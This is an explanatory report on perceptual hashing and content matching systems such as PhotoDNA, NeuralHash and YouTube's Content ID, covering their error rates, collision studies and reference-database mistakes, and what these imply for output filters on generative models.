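# What two decades of content matching systems teach about output filters for generative models

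## What do matching systems and output filters do?

A matching system is software that compares an item, such as a photograph or a song, with a database of known items and reports any that are similar enough. Online platforms have used such systems since the 2000s to find copies of copyrighted works, images of child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound or video on request. An output filter is any check that the model's operator applies to its output before or while the user receives it. Both matching systems and output filters check more material than people could inspect, and both sometimes stop material they should let through. Unlike matching systems, many output filters have no known original to compare with the material they check.

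### Exact and perceptual hashes

The simplest matching systems compare files by their exact hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and an exact hash (also called a "cryptographic" or "hard" hash) stands for one particular sequence of bits. The common MD5 method turns a file of any size into 128 bits, usually written as 32 characters. *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*, by Hany Farid, gives the MD5 hash of a text file that contains only the article's title. The hash begins 7b2cc72c. Changing the first capital "A" to lowercase produces a hash that begins 6df033f2, and no similarity in the remaining characters indicates that the two files were nearly the same. Because of this avalanche effect, a system can usefully check only whether two exact hashes are equal.

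A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. Raising one of those numbers by a single step makes no visible difference, but it changes the file's bits and produces a completely different exact hash. Resizing the picture or saving it in another format also changes the hash. An exact hash therefore almost never produces a false match, but it misses almost every altered copy. The consequences of those misses became clear in March 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed 1.5 million videos of the attack in 24 hours. Farid notes that exact hashing would have stopped re-uploads of the identical file, but not the many versions that people had refilmed, edited or spliced.

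A perceptual hash, or fingerprint, is a short code that a program computes from an item. Items that look or sound alike get similar codes. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives an example that divides a picture into 25 blocks, though eight are enough to show the method.

Suppose the reference picture shows a white house at the left edge of a dark field. The software first normalises the picture by shrinking it to a standard size, discarding the colour and cutting it into two rows of four blocks. Next it extracts features, here the average brightness of each block on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Then it writes the code, with a 1 for every block brighter than the mean of all eight and a 0 for every other block. The table shows the results for the reference, for a copy that someone has brightened and stamped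 with a white logo in the bottom right corner, and for an unrelated picture.

| Picture | Brightness, top row / bottom row | Mean | Code | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 200, 180, 60, 40 / 190, 90, 70, 50 | 110 | 11001000 | 0 |
| Brightened copy with logo | 210, 190, 70, 50 / 200, 100, 80, 180 | 135 | 11001001 | 1 |
| Unrelated picture | 50, 160, 170, 40 / 60, 180, 70, 30 | 95 | 01100100 | 4 |

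The distance in the last column is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two codes differ. Brightening alone would have left the code unchanged, because every block and the mean rise together, but the logo flips one bit. The final step applies a threshold, the largest distance the system treats as a hit. With a threshold of 1, the altered copy is a hit and the unrelated picture is not.

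A second logo might flip a second bit, and then only a threshold of 2 would catch the copy. But the looser threshold also produces more false matches. Of the 256 possible eight-bit codes, 9 lie within one bit of any given reference and 37 lie within two. If unrelated pictures were spread evenly over the codes, 3.5 per cent of them would match a given reference at a threshold of 1, and 14.5 per cent at a threshold of 2. False matches also increase with the size of the database. With twenty unrelated references and a threshold of 1, about half of all innocent pictures would match at least one.

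Real systems use longer codes. Facebook's PDQ produces 256 bits and Apple's NeuralHash produces 96. In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) made about 50 million comparisons between different photographs. For most of the hashes they tried, two unrelated images differed in about half their bits, as they would if each bit were random. PDQ's distances clustered more tightly around one half than those of pHash, an older 64-bit design, which leaves more room for a threshold between altered copies and unrelated images. Randomness is only a rough model, though, because pictures of similar subjects can share a code far more often than chance would suggest. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found this when they ran NeuralHash on faces in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*.

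Designers also choose better features than brightness. Farid starts with average colour, which fails after a slight shift in hue, and works up to the edges between light and dark regions, which survive the shift. PDQ breaks the picture into wave patterns, and NeuralHash uses a neural network. For video, a program can hash individual frames and look for a run of matches. A three-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 5,400 frames, so the program may sample one frame a second and keep 180.

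All these methods measure how similar two pictures are rather than recognising what they depict. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

The other half of a matching system is its reference database, which holds the fingerprints of known items with the labels and instructions attached to them. People have to decide what goes into it. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that compiles a hash list of child sexual abuse material, human assessors look at every image and video and grade its severity. They assessed 514,831 in 2025, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. A match shows only that a new item resembles an entry, and what happens next depends on the label and the person who wrote it.

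### From Audible Magic to NeuralHash

Commercial content matching began with audio. Vance Ikezoye and Jim Schrempp founded Audible Magic in California in 1999 to identify songs by their sound instead of by titles or other attached data. In September 2003, Audible Magic announced a partnership with Palisade Systems, a network security firm, to filter illegal transfers on file-sharing networks. Google licensed Audible Magic's technology for YouTube in February 2007, according to Dilanchian's *Beware of Google bearing copyright tips*.

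In October of that year YouTube introduced its own tool, Video Identification, which it later renamed Content ID. According to Google's announcement, quoted by Dilanchian, YouTube already took a hash of every video it removed for copyright infringement and blocked re-uploads of "that exact video file". The new tool could also find altered copies. YouTube says it compares a fingerprint of each upload with references that its partners supply. When there is a match, the rightsholder can block the video, take the advertising revenue or just track its viewing figures. The digital-rights group EFF notes that rightsholders choose the response in advance and it applies automatically. It adds that a match can arise long after upload, when the database grows or the algorithm changes.

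Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash for still images, to find known child sexual abuse material. Farid, who worked on it, reports that Microsoft put it into Bing and its cloud storage in 2009. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children computes PhotoDNA signatures of known abuse images and shares them with online services, so a platform can search for the images without holding copies of them.

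Sharing of this kind spread to terrorist material on 5 December 2016, when Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft announced a common database to which each would contribute hashes of images and videos it had removed (Kokalitcheva, *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content*, 2016). In their joint statement, the companies promised that each would review matches under its own definition of terrorism rather than remove them automatically (Google, *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*). The four companies then set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the database. In 2024 it covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts (GIFCT, 2025).

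Facebook released PDQ and a companion tool for video in August 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) calls this the first time the company had shared such technology. Anyone can read and run the code, which helps researchers find faults in it. Farid points out that this openness also helps people who want to avoid detection.

In August 2021, Apple proposed comparing images on the customer's phone instead of on the company's servers. The phone would use a hash function called NeuralHash to compute a code for each photo being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and check it against a list of known abuse images. Apple could examine an account only after the number of matches passed a set minimum. Privacy groups objected, and Apple delayed the plan within weeks. It abandoned the plan in December 2022, stating that "children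 can be protected without companies combing through personal data" (KSL NewsRadio, *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*). NeuralHash is still on Apple devices, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report, and Apple has not disclosed what it does there.

The second part of Apple's 2021 package, as EFF described it, was a machine-learning program that would run on the phones of many minors, look for "sexually explicit" material and notify the parents. It would have to classify each image from its content alone, without a list of known pictures to match it against. Many output filters must also classify content without such a list.

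### Where an output filter sits

A generative service may screen a user's request before the model answers it. The output filter then checks the answer on its way to the user. An image usually comes out whole, so the filter can check the finished picture. Text comes out a few characters at a time, so the operator can either hold the answer back until the check is complete, which makes the user wait, or check the words as they appear, which may let part of a forbidden answer through. After a hit, the service may withhold the output, replace it with a refusal, have the model try again, or send the case to a human reviewer. A platform can rescan old uploads when its database grows, but a generative service can't take back an output that the user has already copied.

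There are two kinds of output filter. A reference-based output filter is a matching system that uses a reference database and a threshold to find copies of known works in a model's outputs. It suits cases where there is a known work to copy, such as a song's lyrics or a famous photograph. An output classifier scores whether an output belongs to a forbidden category, such as sexual images of children or instructions for making a weapon. Its developers train it on examples, but it does not search for the nearest example when it runs. The operator chooses the score above which an output counts as a hit.

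The difference follows an older division of labour in content moderation. Ofcom distinguishes detecting known harmful content, which hashing suits, from identifying new harmful content, for which platforms have relied on human moderators with some automated help. A generative model can produce a new item at every request. A hash list can hold only what somebody has already found, so it has no entry for a newly generated weapon recipe.

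The institutions behind the two kinds of filter overlap. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among seven companies that joined in 2025. Membership alone does not show that a company compares its models' outputs with the shared hashes.

### How to count the errors

This kind of check has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a forbidden item that the filter flags, and a false positive is a harmless item that it flags. A false negative is a forbidden item that it lets through, and a true negative is a harmless item that it lets through.

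A matching system can be wrong about which work an item contains or about whether the item is forbidden. Matching accuracy is how often a reported match names the right work. Enforcement accuracy is how often the action taken fits the item's legal or policy status. For example, a system can correctly identify a song in a video but wrongly block the video when its maker had the right to use the song.

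Four rates describe how a filter performs:

- The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless items that the filter flags.
- The false negative rate, m, is the share of forbidden items that it does not flag.
- The base rate, b, is the share of all checked items that are in fact forbidden.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged items that are harmless.

The first and last are easy to confuse, and they can lie very far apart. The formula that connects them is:

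False discovery rate = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b]

The numerator is the share of all checked items that are harmless but flagged. The denominator adds the share that are forbidden and caught. For example, a filter might check a million outputs, of which one in a thousand is forbidden. It flags 1 per cent of the harmless outputs and misses 10 per cent of the forbidden ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
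|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The false positive rate is 1 per cent, but 9,990 of the 10,890 flagged outputs are harmless, so the false discovery rate is about 92 per cent. If one output in ten were forbidden, the same filter would have a false discovery rate of about 9 per cent. An operator therefore cannot use a vendor's false positive rate to predict what share of flags will be wrong without also knowing the base rate, the share of all outputs that are forbidden.

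The base rate is hard to learn. Reviewers can read the flagged outputs and count the mistakes, but the outputs the filter should have flagged and didn't are mixed in with everything else it let through. In the example, a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 unflagged outputs, on average, to find one that the filter missed.

This arithmetic is the same for a fingerprint and for a classifier, but the evidence behind each entry in the table differs. A reviewer with access to the original can check a matching system's hit by comparing the two items to see whether one is a copy of the other. A classifier's hit comes with only a score and a written category, and two careful reviewers may disagree about whether the output falls inside that category. Platforms have two decades of experience with matching errors, and how much of it applies to classifiers depends on what changes when there is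 no original to compare with.

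## How often do fingerprints match the wrong thing?

The usually cited error rate for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's fingerprint for still images, is one in 50 billion. Apple promised that its NeuralHash system would have less than a one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging any given account. The first figure is for single images, while the second is for whole accounts after several safeguards. Neither comes from a published test that measured such a low error rate.

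### Where the advertised rates came from

The PhotoDNA figure began as a requirement. In 2008, the year before Microsoft first used the software, the company drew up conditions for it with Farid and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote one condition, that the technology should misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) told a US House committee that this was PhotoDNA's "expected error rate", but gave no method. In 2023 the European Commission reported the same rate to the EU's Parliament and Council as an estimate "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace the Commission's figure to Farid's testimony and know of no independent and rigorous evaluation that confirms it.

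Farid was less confident about the requirements. On the SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), the interviewer listed them and suggested that they had been "set up to fail". Farid agreed and called them "impossible with the technology then, and even today". He also said the companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem, so he may not have been thinking of the narrower task of matching known pictures.

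Supporting a rate of one in 50 billion by direct testing would take about 150 billion harmless images without a single false match. After n harmless images with no false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, mentions an NCMEC study that claimed an even lower rate, fewer than one false positive in a trillion. He suspects that the number mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions.

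Apple (2021) compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the hashes of NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. For planning, Apple assumed a much higher rate of one false match per million images, then required about 30 matches before anyone could examine an account. It calculated its one in a trillion figure from that assumed rate and threshold.

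Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, a critique of Apple's plan, objected that the error rate depends on the length of the list, which Apple had not disclosed. Apple also said almost nothing about what the 100 million photographs showed, and a hash function's error rate may differ between kinds of image. The pornography test was too small to settle whether it does, because zero errors in 500,000 images is compatible with a true rate of six per million, six times what Apple assumed as its worst case.

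The reliability of these systems is still disputed. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists and security researchers had signed an open letter against EU proposals that they say could allow indiscriminate scanning of private messages. They warn that the detection technologies are unreliable, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026).

### A test on 202,599 faces

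Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested both systems on 202,599 photographs of celebrities from a public research collection and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose pictures of faces because faces are common both in abuse images and in the photographs on people's phones. Nobody had altered the pictures to force a match. The researchers computed each picture's code and looked for pairs of codes close enough to count as a match. They then sorted the matching pairs by eye and resolved unclear cases in the software's favor. They call a match between visibly different pictures an illegitimate collision, which this report shortens to collision.

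NeuralHash produced its first collision after about 70,000 faces. If the 96 bits of its hash were random and independent, the first collision would have taken about 280 trillion images on average. Heavily blurring the same pictures raised the number of collisions from 12 to 270. An equally large set of photographs without people produced no collisions with either system.

PhotoDNA describes a picture with 144 numbers, each from 0 to 255 (1,152 bits in total). To compare two pictures, the researchers squared the differences between corresponding numbers, added them up and took the square root. Microsoft has not published its distance measure or its threshold, so they tried thresholds of 150 and 175, the ends of the range Steinebach had recommended. At least 4,629 images in the collection were known to duplicate or closely resemble another, and the researchers counted how many of these each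 system missed.

| | NeuralHash, identical codes | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 12 | 1 | 32 |
| Images involved | 24 | 2 | 64 |
| Similar images missed | 64.7 per cent | 24.1 per cent | 17.8 per cent |

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that both functions miss more than 20 per cent, which is true for NeuralHash and for PhotoDNA at the stricter threshold, but not for PhotoDNA at a threshold of 175. Apple told them that it had reproduced all their NeuralHash results and was looking for solutions. The NeuralHash column counts only identical codes, but the researchers note that Apple's design also accepted near matches, which would reduce the misses and add collisions.

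Steinebach had reported much better results for PhotoDNA. At thresholds between 150 and 175, he saw no collisions, and the software recognised about 99 per cent of copies after many common operations such as compression and resizing. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Steinebach made far fewer comparisons. In his main collision test, he compared 600 randomly chosen photographs with a collection of 160,000, which makes 96 million comparisons, while the face study made almost 20 billion. At the collision rate the face study found for threshold 175, he should have expected 0.16 collisions, so zero was the most likely outcome.

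The disagreement about misses is partly about what counts as a copy. Steinebach made his copies by processing a file, and treated matches between different photographs from one series as collisions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also counted pairs in which the same person holds a very similar pose as copies. Two snapshots taken a second apart could therefore count as a miss in their study if they didn't match, and as a collision in Steinebach's if they did.

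The subject of the pictures makes a larger difference. The face study found 12 collisions in 20 billion pairs, about 300 times the rate Dwyer found in ImageNet, a general research collection. His count, quoted in the Hacker News thread *ImageNet contains naturally occurring Apple NeuralHash collisions* (2021), was two collisions among 1.43 million images, or about a trillion distinct pairs. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their work as the first to demonstrate exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, but Dwyer had reported some in *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions* (2021), within weeks of Apple's announcement.

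### Why 1,152 bits can behave like 34

To extend their results to larger sets, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked how long an ideal hash would have to be to produce as many collisions as they saw. An ideal hash of n′ bits is one in which every bit is a fair coin toss, independent of the rest. Two unrelated images then get the same code with a chance of 1 in 2^n′. In a set of N different images, each image has N − 1 chances to collide, so the expected number q that share a code with at least one other is:

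q = N × [1 − (1 − 1/2^n′)^(N − 1)]

Given q and N, one can solve for n′, the effective hash length. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 197,970 faces. At threshold 150, two of them collided, giving an effective length of 34.2 bits. At threshold 175, 64 collided, giving 29.2 bits. NeuralHash has an effective length of 30.7 bits on the same pictures and 26.0 bits on the heavily blurred ones.

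So many bits are lost for two reasons. First, a threshold accepts every code within a set distance of each reference, as the earlier eight-bit example accepted 37 codes at a distance of up to 2. Second, the bits carry overlapping information when the pictures resemble each other, and a bit that repeats another doesn't help to tell two pictures apart. On photographs without people, each of NeuralHash's 96 bits was a 1 in roughly half of the images. On faces, 30 of the bits were a 1 in less than 35 or more than 65 per cent of the images, and many pairs of bits tended to have the same value or opposite values.

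The formula then gives the share of images in a larger set that would collide with at least one other:

| Different face images in the set | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.005 per cent | 0.16 per cent |
| 10 million | 0.05 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| 100 million | 0.51 per cent | 15 per cent |

The paper prints 16.1 per cent for the last entry, but its own formula gives about 15. A bigger weakness is that the column for threshold 150 is based on a single collision. One collision in 20 billion pairs is consistent with true rates from about one in 3.5 billion to one in 770 billion. The 32 collisions at threshold 175 are much stronger evidence.

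A small test can also be misleading, because the number of colliding pairs grows with the number of comparisons. Among the celebrity photographs in the table, loosening the threshold from 150 to 175 caught 294 more similar images and added only 31 collisions. A set ten times as large would contain about a hundred times as many colliding pairs.

### From one set of images to a reference list

A platform compares each user's photograph with a reference database, not with every other user's photographs, so the collision formula does not apply. For a list of D hashes, the chance that a harmless image matches at least one is about D/2^n′, as long as the result is small. The false positive rate therefore depends on the length of the list and not on how many images people upload. The same would be true of a reference-based output filter, whose false positive rate would rise with every protected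 work its operator added.

Figures in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) allow a rough check. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as child sexual abuse material. If its list held 5 million hashes and the effective length was 34.2 bits, each item would have a 0.025 per cent chance of a false match. That would produce 2.4 million false matches in the year, more than 90 times the number of items Microsoft identified. At 29.2 bits, there would be about 78 million.

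Human review could explain part of the gap if Microsoft's reviewers discarded false hits before the company made its count. But they would have had to discard about 6,600 a day, or about 99 of every 100 hits. The estimate may also assume too long a list. Steinebach cites totals from 300,000 images to 29 million hashes, though the larger total mixes exact, image and video hashes. With 300,000 entries, the estimate falls to about 146,000 false hits, still several times the number of items identified. Microsoft may also use a stricter threshold than 150.

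The most likely explanation is that the images differ. The face study compared portraits with portraits, most of them frontal, while the items that pass through Microsoft's services probably include documents, screenshots and landscapes, and the reference images are not celebrity portraits. According to the same report, LinkedIn processed over 22 million images from the EU in 2024 and identified one as abuse material, whereas the calculation above would give about 5,600 false hits. So the effective length measured on faces cannot be right for ordinary traffic as a whole. It may still be about right for a user whose pictures are mostly faces, and an average over all users would hide that user's risk.

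None of this makes one in 50 billion plausible as a rate per image, which would need an effective length of about 58 bits with a list of 5 million hashes. Farid didn't specify the unit in his testimony, and the figure is much more plausible as a rate per comparison between two hashes. The face study found one collision in about 20 billion comparisons at threshold 150, which is close, given that a single collision allows only a rough estimate. But a service with 5 million references compares every photograph with all of them, so a rate of one in 20 billion per comparison becomes one in 4,000 per photograph.

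### What the platforms report

Companies that scan private messages in the EU have to report their errors. In the reports the European Commission collected for 2023 and 2024, the companies listed few errors, but they counted them in different ways.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18 of 1,576 (1.14 per cent) | 10 of 1,834 (0.54 per cent) | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm, out of all hash matches |
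| Meta | 11,600 of 3.6 million (0.32 per cent) | 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.12 per cent) | Items restored and account actions reversed, out of items acted on |
| Microsoft | No rate | No rate | The company called its data insufficient, and reported reversals connected with 34 items |

A fourth company, Yubo, reported much higher error rates, but for new material and grooming, which fingerprints cannot find.

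Google's ratio is a false discovery rate. In 2024, Google's reviewers looked at the flagged items and rejected 10. Some of the 10 may have been correct matches to pictures that should never have been on the list, so even this number may include errors that the fingerprint didn't cause.

Meta's ratio depends on which decisions its users appeal. In 2024 they appealed against decisions on about 76,900 items, roughly 5 per cent of those Meta had acted on, and Meta restored 1,800. A mistake that nobody appealed counts as a correct decision, and false matches that a reviewer rejected before Meta acted are left out. Meta's lower percentage therefore does not show that its matching is better than Google's. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel treat the 0.12 per cent as in line with their own estimates, but they had estimated the share of harmless images that collide, whereas Meta's figure is a share of the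 items it had already acted on.

None of the three companies gave enough data to calculate a false positive rate. Google and Meta did not say how many items they checked. Microsoft did, but gave no error rate. Combining Microsoft's and Google's figures gives an order-of-magnitude estimate. Microsoft identified about 2.7 abusive items per million checked. If Google's false discovery rate for 2024 applied to similar traffic, about one harmless item in 70 million would produce a false match.

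This is a rough estimate, since the two companies run different services and use different software, but it is close to Apple's measured rate of three in 100 million, or one in 33 million. Both rates are far lower than the face study would suggest for a long list, and hundreds of times higher than one in 50 billion. Errors by the fingerprint itself seem to be very rare for known material in mixed traffic. The evidence comes from companies testing or reviewing their own systems on images that outsiders cannot see.

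### How thirty matches can be safer than one

Apple planned to act on an account only after about 30 matches, so that a single false match would do no harm. A second, independent hash would then check low-resolution versions of the matching pictures, and human reviewers would look at any that still matched.

The rule reduces false reports by requiring multiple matches. For a library of 100,000 harmless photographs, Apple's assumed false positive rate of one in a million gives an expected 0.1 false matches. The chance of at least one is about 10 per cent, which would be intolerable if a single match led to a report. The chance falls to about one in 200 for at least two false matches, about one in 6,500 for at least three, and less than one in 10^60 for at least 30.

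Apple chose a threshold of 30 matches to keep the risk below one in a trillion even for a photo library larger than any its customers had. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that the size of that library can be calculated from these numbers. It is nearly 6 million photographs.

The rule thus leaves a large margin for most people, even if Apple greatly underestimated the hash's false positive rate. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a hundred times Apple's worst case, the owner of the 100,000 photographs would still face a risk of only about one in 4 million.

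This margin also meant more misses, because Apple would never be alerted to an account with 29 matching pictures. If NeuralHash missed altered copies as often as it missed similar faces in the test, an account would need about 85 altered copies before 30 matches became likely.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but people often take several pictures of the same scene within seconds. Steinebach found that PhotoDNA gives similar codes to photographs from one series, so if one is falsely matched, the others are more likely to be too. In the extreme case, the 100,000 photographs would consist of series of 30, and all 30 would match whenever one did. The library would then contain only about 3,300 independent chances of error, and the risk of reaching 30 false matches would be about one in 300. The risk for a real library lies somewhere between the two results. Apple did not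 report grouping its 100 million test photographs by owner, which it would have needed to do to measure how strongly false matches cluster within one person's library.

An operator of a generative model could apply a similar rule to an output classifier and act only after the classifier had flagged a user several times. Dependence between false positives would probably be a bigger problem than it is in fingerprint matching. A nurse who asks thirty questions about overdoses in one evening may get thirty false positives for the same reason.

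False matches can also be linked because someone created them deliberately. Educated Guesswork considers Apple's procedure reasonable as long as nobody is forging matches, but a person who can make one harmless picture match can make thirty. Apple included a second hash and reviewers to catch such cases.

Neither safeguard would help where the pictures really are abusive but someone else put them in the account. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* describes cases from 2024 in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, in which intruders took over accounts on several social media platforms and used them to post abuse material. Automated systems flagged the posts, and the platforms reported the account holders. Prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations after concluding that the account holders had done nothing wrong. Each additional match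 from a hijacked account was evidence only about the intruder.

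## Why do correct matches still lead to wrong decisions?

Even a perfect fingerprint would lead to some wrong decisions, because a correct match establishes only that an upload contains a known song, film or picture. Whether the platform should act also depends on who owns the item, whether its copyright has expired and what the uploader is using it for. The platform relies on labels in its reference database for ownership and copyright status, and for copyrighted works the claimant usually supplied those labels. It usually has no information about the uploader's purpose.

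The best evidence comes from YouTube's Content ID, because outsiders can upload music whose legal status they already know and see what happens.

### An audit with known answers

*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues dated July 2026, describes a test of this kind. The researchers uploaded 15,740 videos to YouTube, each with a blank screen and a piece of music. The videos were private, so nobody else could watch them, but Content ID still scanned them. For each claim, the researchers recorded who made it, which countries it covered, what the claimant wanted YouTube to do, and whether it concerned the composition or the recording.

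The rights to a composition and to a recording of it often have different owners. Anyone may record a Bach suite, because the composition is out of copyright, but a record label may own the rights to a particular recording. According to a Google patent, Content ID first compares the sound of an upload with known recordings. If it finds no match, it compares the melody with known compositions, which can catch a cover version.

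The results come from three samples. The first contained 30-second clips of commercial recordings from Spotify, in every genre. The second contained recordings of old classical works, which the performers or publishers had released under Creative Commons licences that let anyone reuse them. Nearly half came from concerts at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. YouTube's rules exclude such recordings from Content ID, so any claim on them was an error. The third covered 630 works by 22 composers of the early twentieth century. All the works were still in copyright in the EU, but only some were still in copyright in the US.

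| Sample | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 clips of recordings in copyright | A claim on every clip whose owner uses Content ID | Claims on 2,186 clips (54.7 per cent) |
| 790 free recordings of old classical works | No claims | Claims on 359 recordings (45.4 per cent) |
| 641 claims on works in copyright in the EU but not in the US | No claim covers the US | 315 claims cover the US (49.1 per cent) |

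When Content ID claimed one of the commercial clips, it named the right work 97.9 per cent of the time. It was much less accurate at deciding which clips to claim. *Out of Tune?*, an earlier conference abstract on the project by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, reported rates of 45 per cent each for wrongful and missing claims.

The 45.4 per cent in the second row is not Content ID's false positive rate across YouTube. All 790 recordings are of classical works, and the database probably holds other performances of many of them. Most harmless videos contain nothing that similar to a database entry.

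### Recordings that nobody registered

The fingerprint can explain only a small part of the missing claims. In 2007, Google engineers published tests of a similar music-matching algorithm. It recognised about 90 per cent of recordings from degraded ten-second snippets, and 99.7 per cent from full tracks. Arnórsson and colleagues used these figures as a plausible range for Content ID. At the lower figure, the share of recognisable clips that received a correct claim would be:

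0.547 × 0.979 / 0.90 = 59.5 per cent

The other 40.5 per cent had no correct claim for some other reason.

Who owned the recording made a much larger difference. Content ID claimed about 90 per cent of the clips from the three major record companies (Universal, Sony and Warner) but only 51 per cent of those from independent labels, though it used the same technology on both. Popularity also mattered more for the independents. From the least to the most popular recordings on Spotify's scale, the chance of a claim rose by 67 percentage points for independent labels and about 25 for the majors.

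The most likely explanation is that many independent recordings are not in the database. Only 7,626 organisations have access to Content ID, and a small label usually has to go through an intermediary that takes a fee or a share of the revenue. Some labels may have decided that this was not worth the money. The audit could not distinguish them from labels that wanted to take part but couldn't, so some claims may be missing because the owner chose not to take part.

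### The right piece in the wrong recording

The false claims on classical music are harder to explain. The 359 recordings received 417 claims, of which 386 (92.6 per cent) named the right composition. The draft attributes these errors largely to incomplete or unverified rights data, but it also reports that Content ID consistently matched them to the wrong recording. For example, it might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another artist's 2010 recording.

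Of the 417 false claims in this sample, 295 were for rights in a recording. These claims were wrong even when they named the right composition, because the claimant owned at most a performance that was not in the video. About 71 per cent of the false claims therefore seem to involve an error in the comparison. The other 122 were for rights in compositions that were out of copyright, so the error was in the database.

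It is uncertain how many of the errors were wrong matches and how many were correct matches to mislabelled references. The two would look the same to the researchers, who could see the title and artist attached to a claim but could not listen to the reference recording. Still, fingerprinting probably caused more of the errors than the draft attributes to it. Two pianists who play the same notes at a similar speed produce similar sounds, and the melody comparison that catches cover versions has to ignore the differences between performances.

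Nearly all these claimants wanted to collect the advertising revenue rather than remove the video, and they chose to block it in only 11 of the 417 cases. Viewers may not notice a wrongful claim of this kind, because the video stays online and only the payments change.

### One wrong entry and hundreds of removals

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a figure on the ground with batons. Sixteen months later, Facebook's parent company, Meta, removed the cartoon automatically because it matched an entry in a reference database for content about criminal organisations. In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta's decisions on individual posts, found that the software had correctly recognised the picture, but that the picture should never have been in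 the database.

Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before a picture entered this database. That protects against one reviewer's mistake, but two reviewers who misunderstand a cartoon in the same way will agree to add it.

Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of the appeals. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the database entry in place, so it could still match other copies. The user whose case reached the Board was one of the five who lost. In that user's appeal, Meta dropped its original reason for the removal and decided instead that the cartoon broke its rule on inciting violence. It later conceded that both decisions were wrong.

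The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but nobody had reviewed the entry when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta then reversed all the remaining removals of the cartoon. The system had apparently matched the cartoon correctly every time, but every resulting removal was wrong. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals.

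Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, sets out the company's response. Some teams had an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals if they make up a reasonable share of the total. Reviewers then recheck the entry. With 210 successes in 215 appeals, the cartoon would have met almost any such condition early on. Reviewers can also move a harmless picture to an "ignore" database so that later copies stay up. Meta expected more teams to adopt the circuit breaker but would not set one deadline for all its databases. It also declined to publish error rates for wrongly added content, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system could mislead.

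A reference can also be partly valid but include material that the claimant doesn't own. YouTube describes a case in which a news channel supplied Content ID with Mars rover footage that NASA had placed in the public domain. The channel ended up with claims against everyone else who used the footage, including NASA. In another of YouTube's examples, a talk show's owner registers a complete episode that includes a clip from a guest's new film. Content ID may then claim the filmmaker's own upload of that clip. The match is again correct, but the talk show's owner has rights to only part of the registered episode.

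YouTube has a team that looks for such references. The team can ask the owner to exclude the disputed segment or withdraw the whole file, and it removes the file if the owner doesn't answer. Once a reference is gone, YouTube releases every claim that depended on it. In the Colombian case, by contrast, users won 210 appeals one at a time before Meta reversed the remaining removals.

### Claimants who own nothing

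The most expensive documented abuse of Content ID did not depend on a matching error. Two men set up a company called MediaMuv and falsely claimed to own more than 50,000 songs. They collected about $23.4 million in royalties, according to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023). That is less than $470 a song on average, which may help explain how the scheme grew so large. Both men pleaded guilty, and one was sentenced to 70 months in prison. The prosecutors refer to the platform only as "Y.T.", but TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* identifies the system as Content ID.

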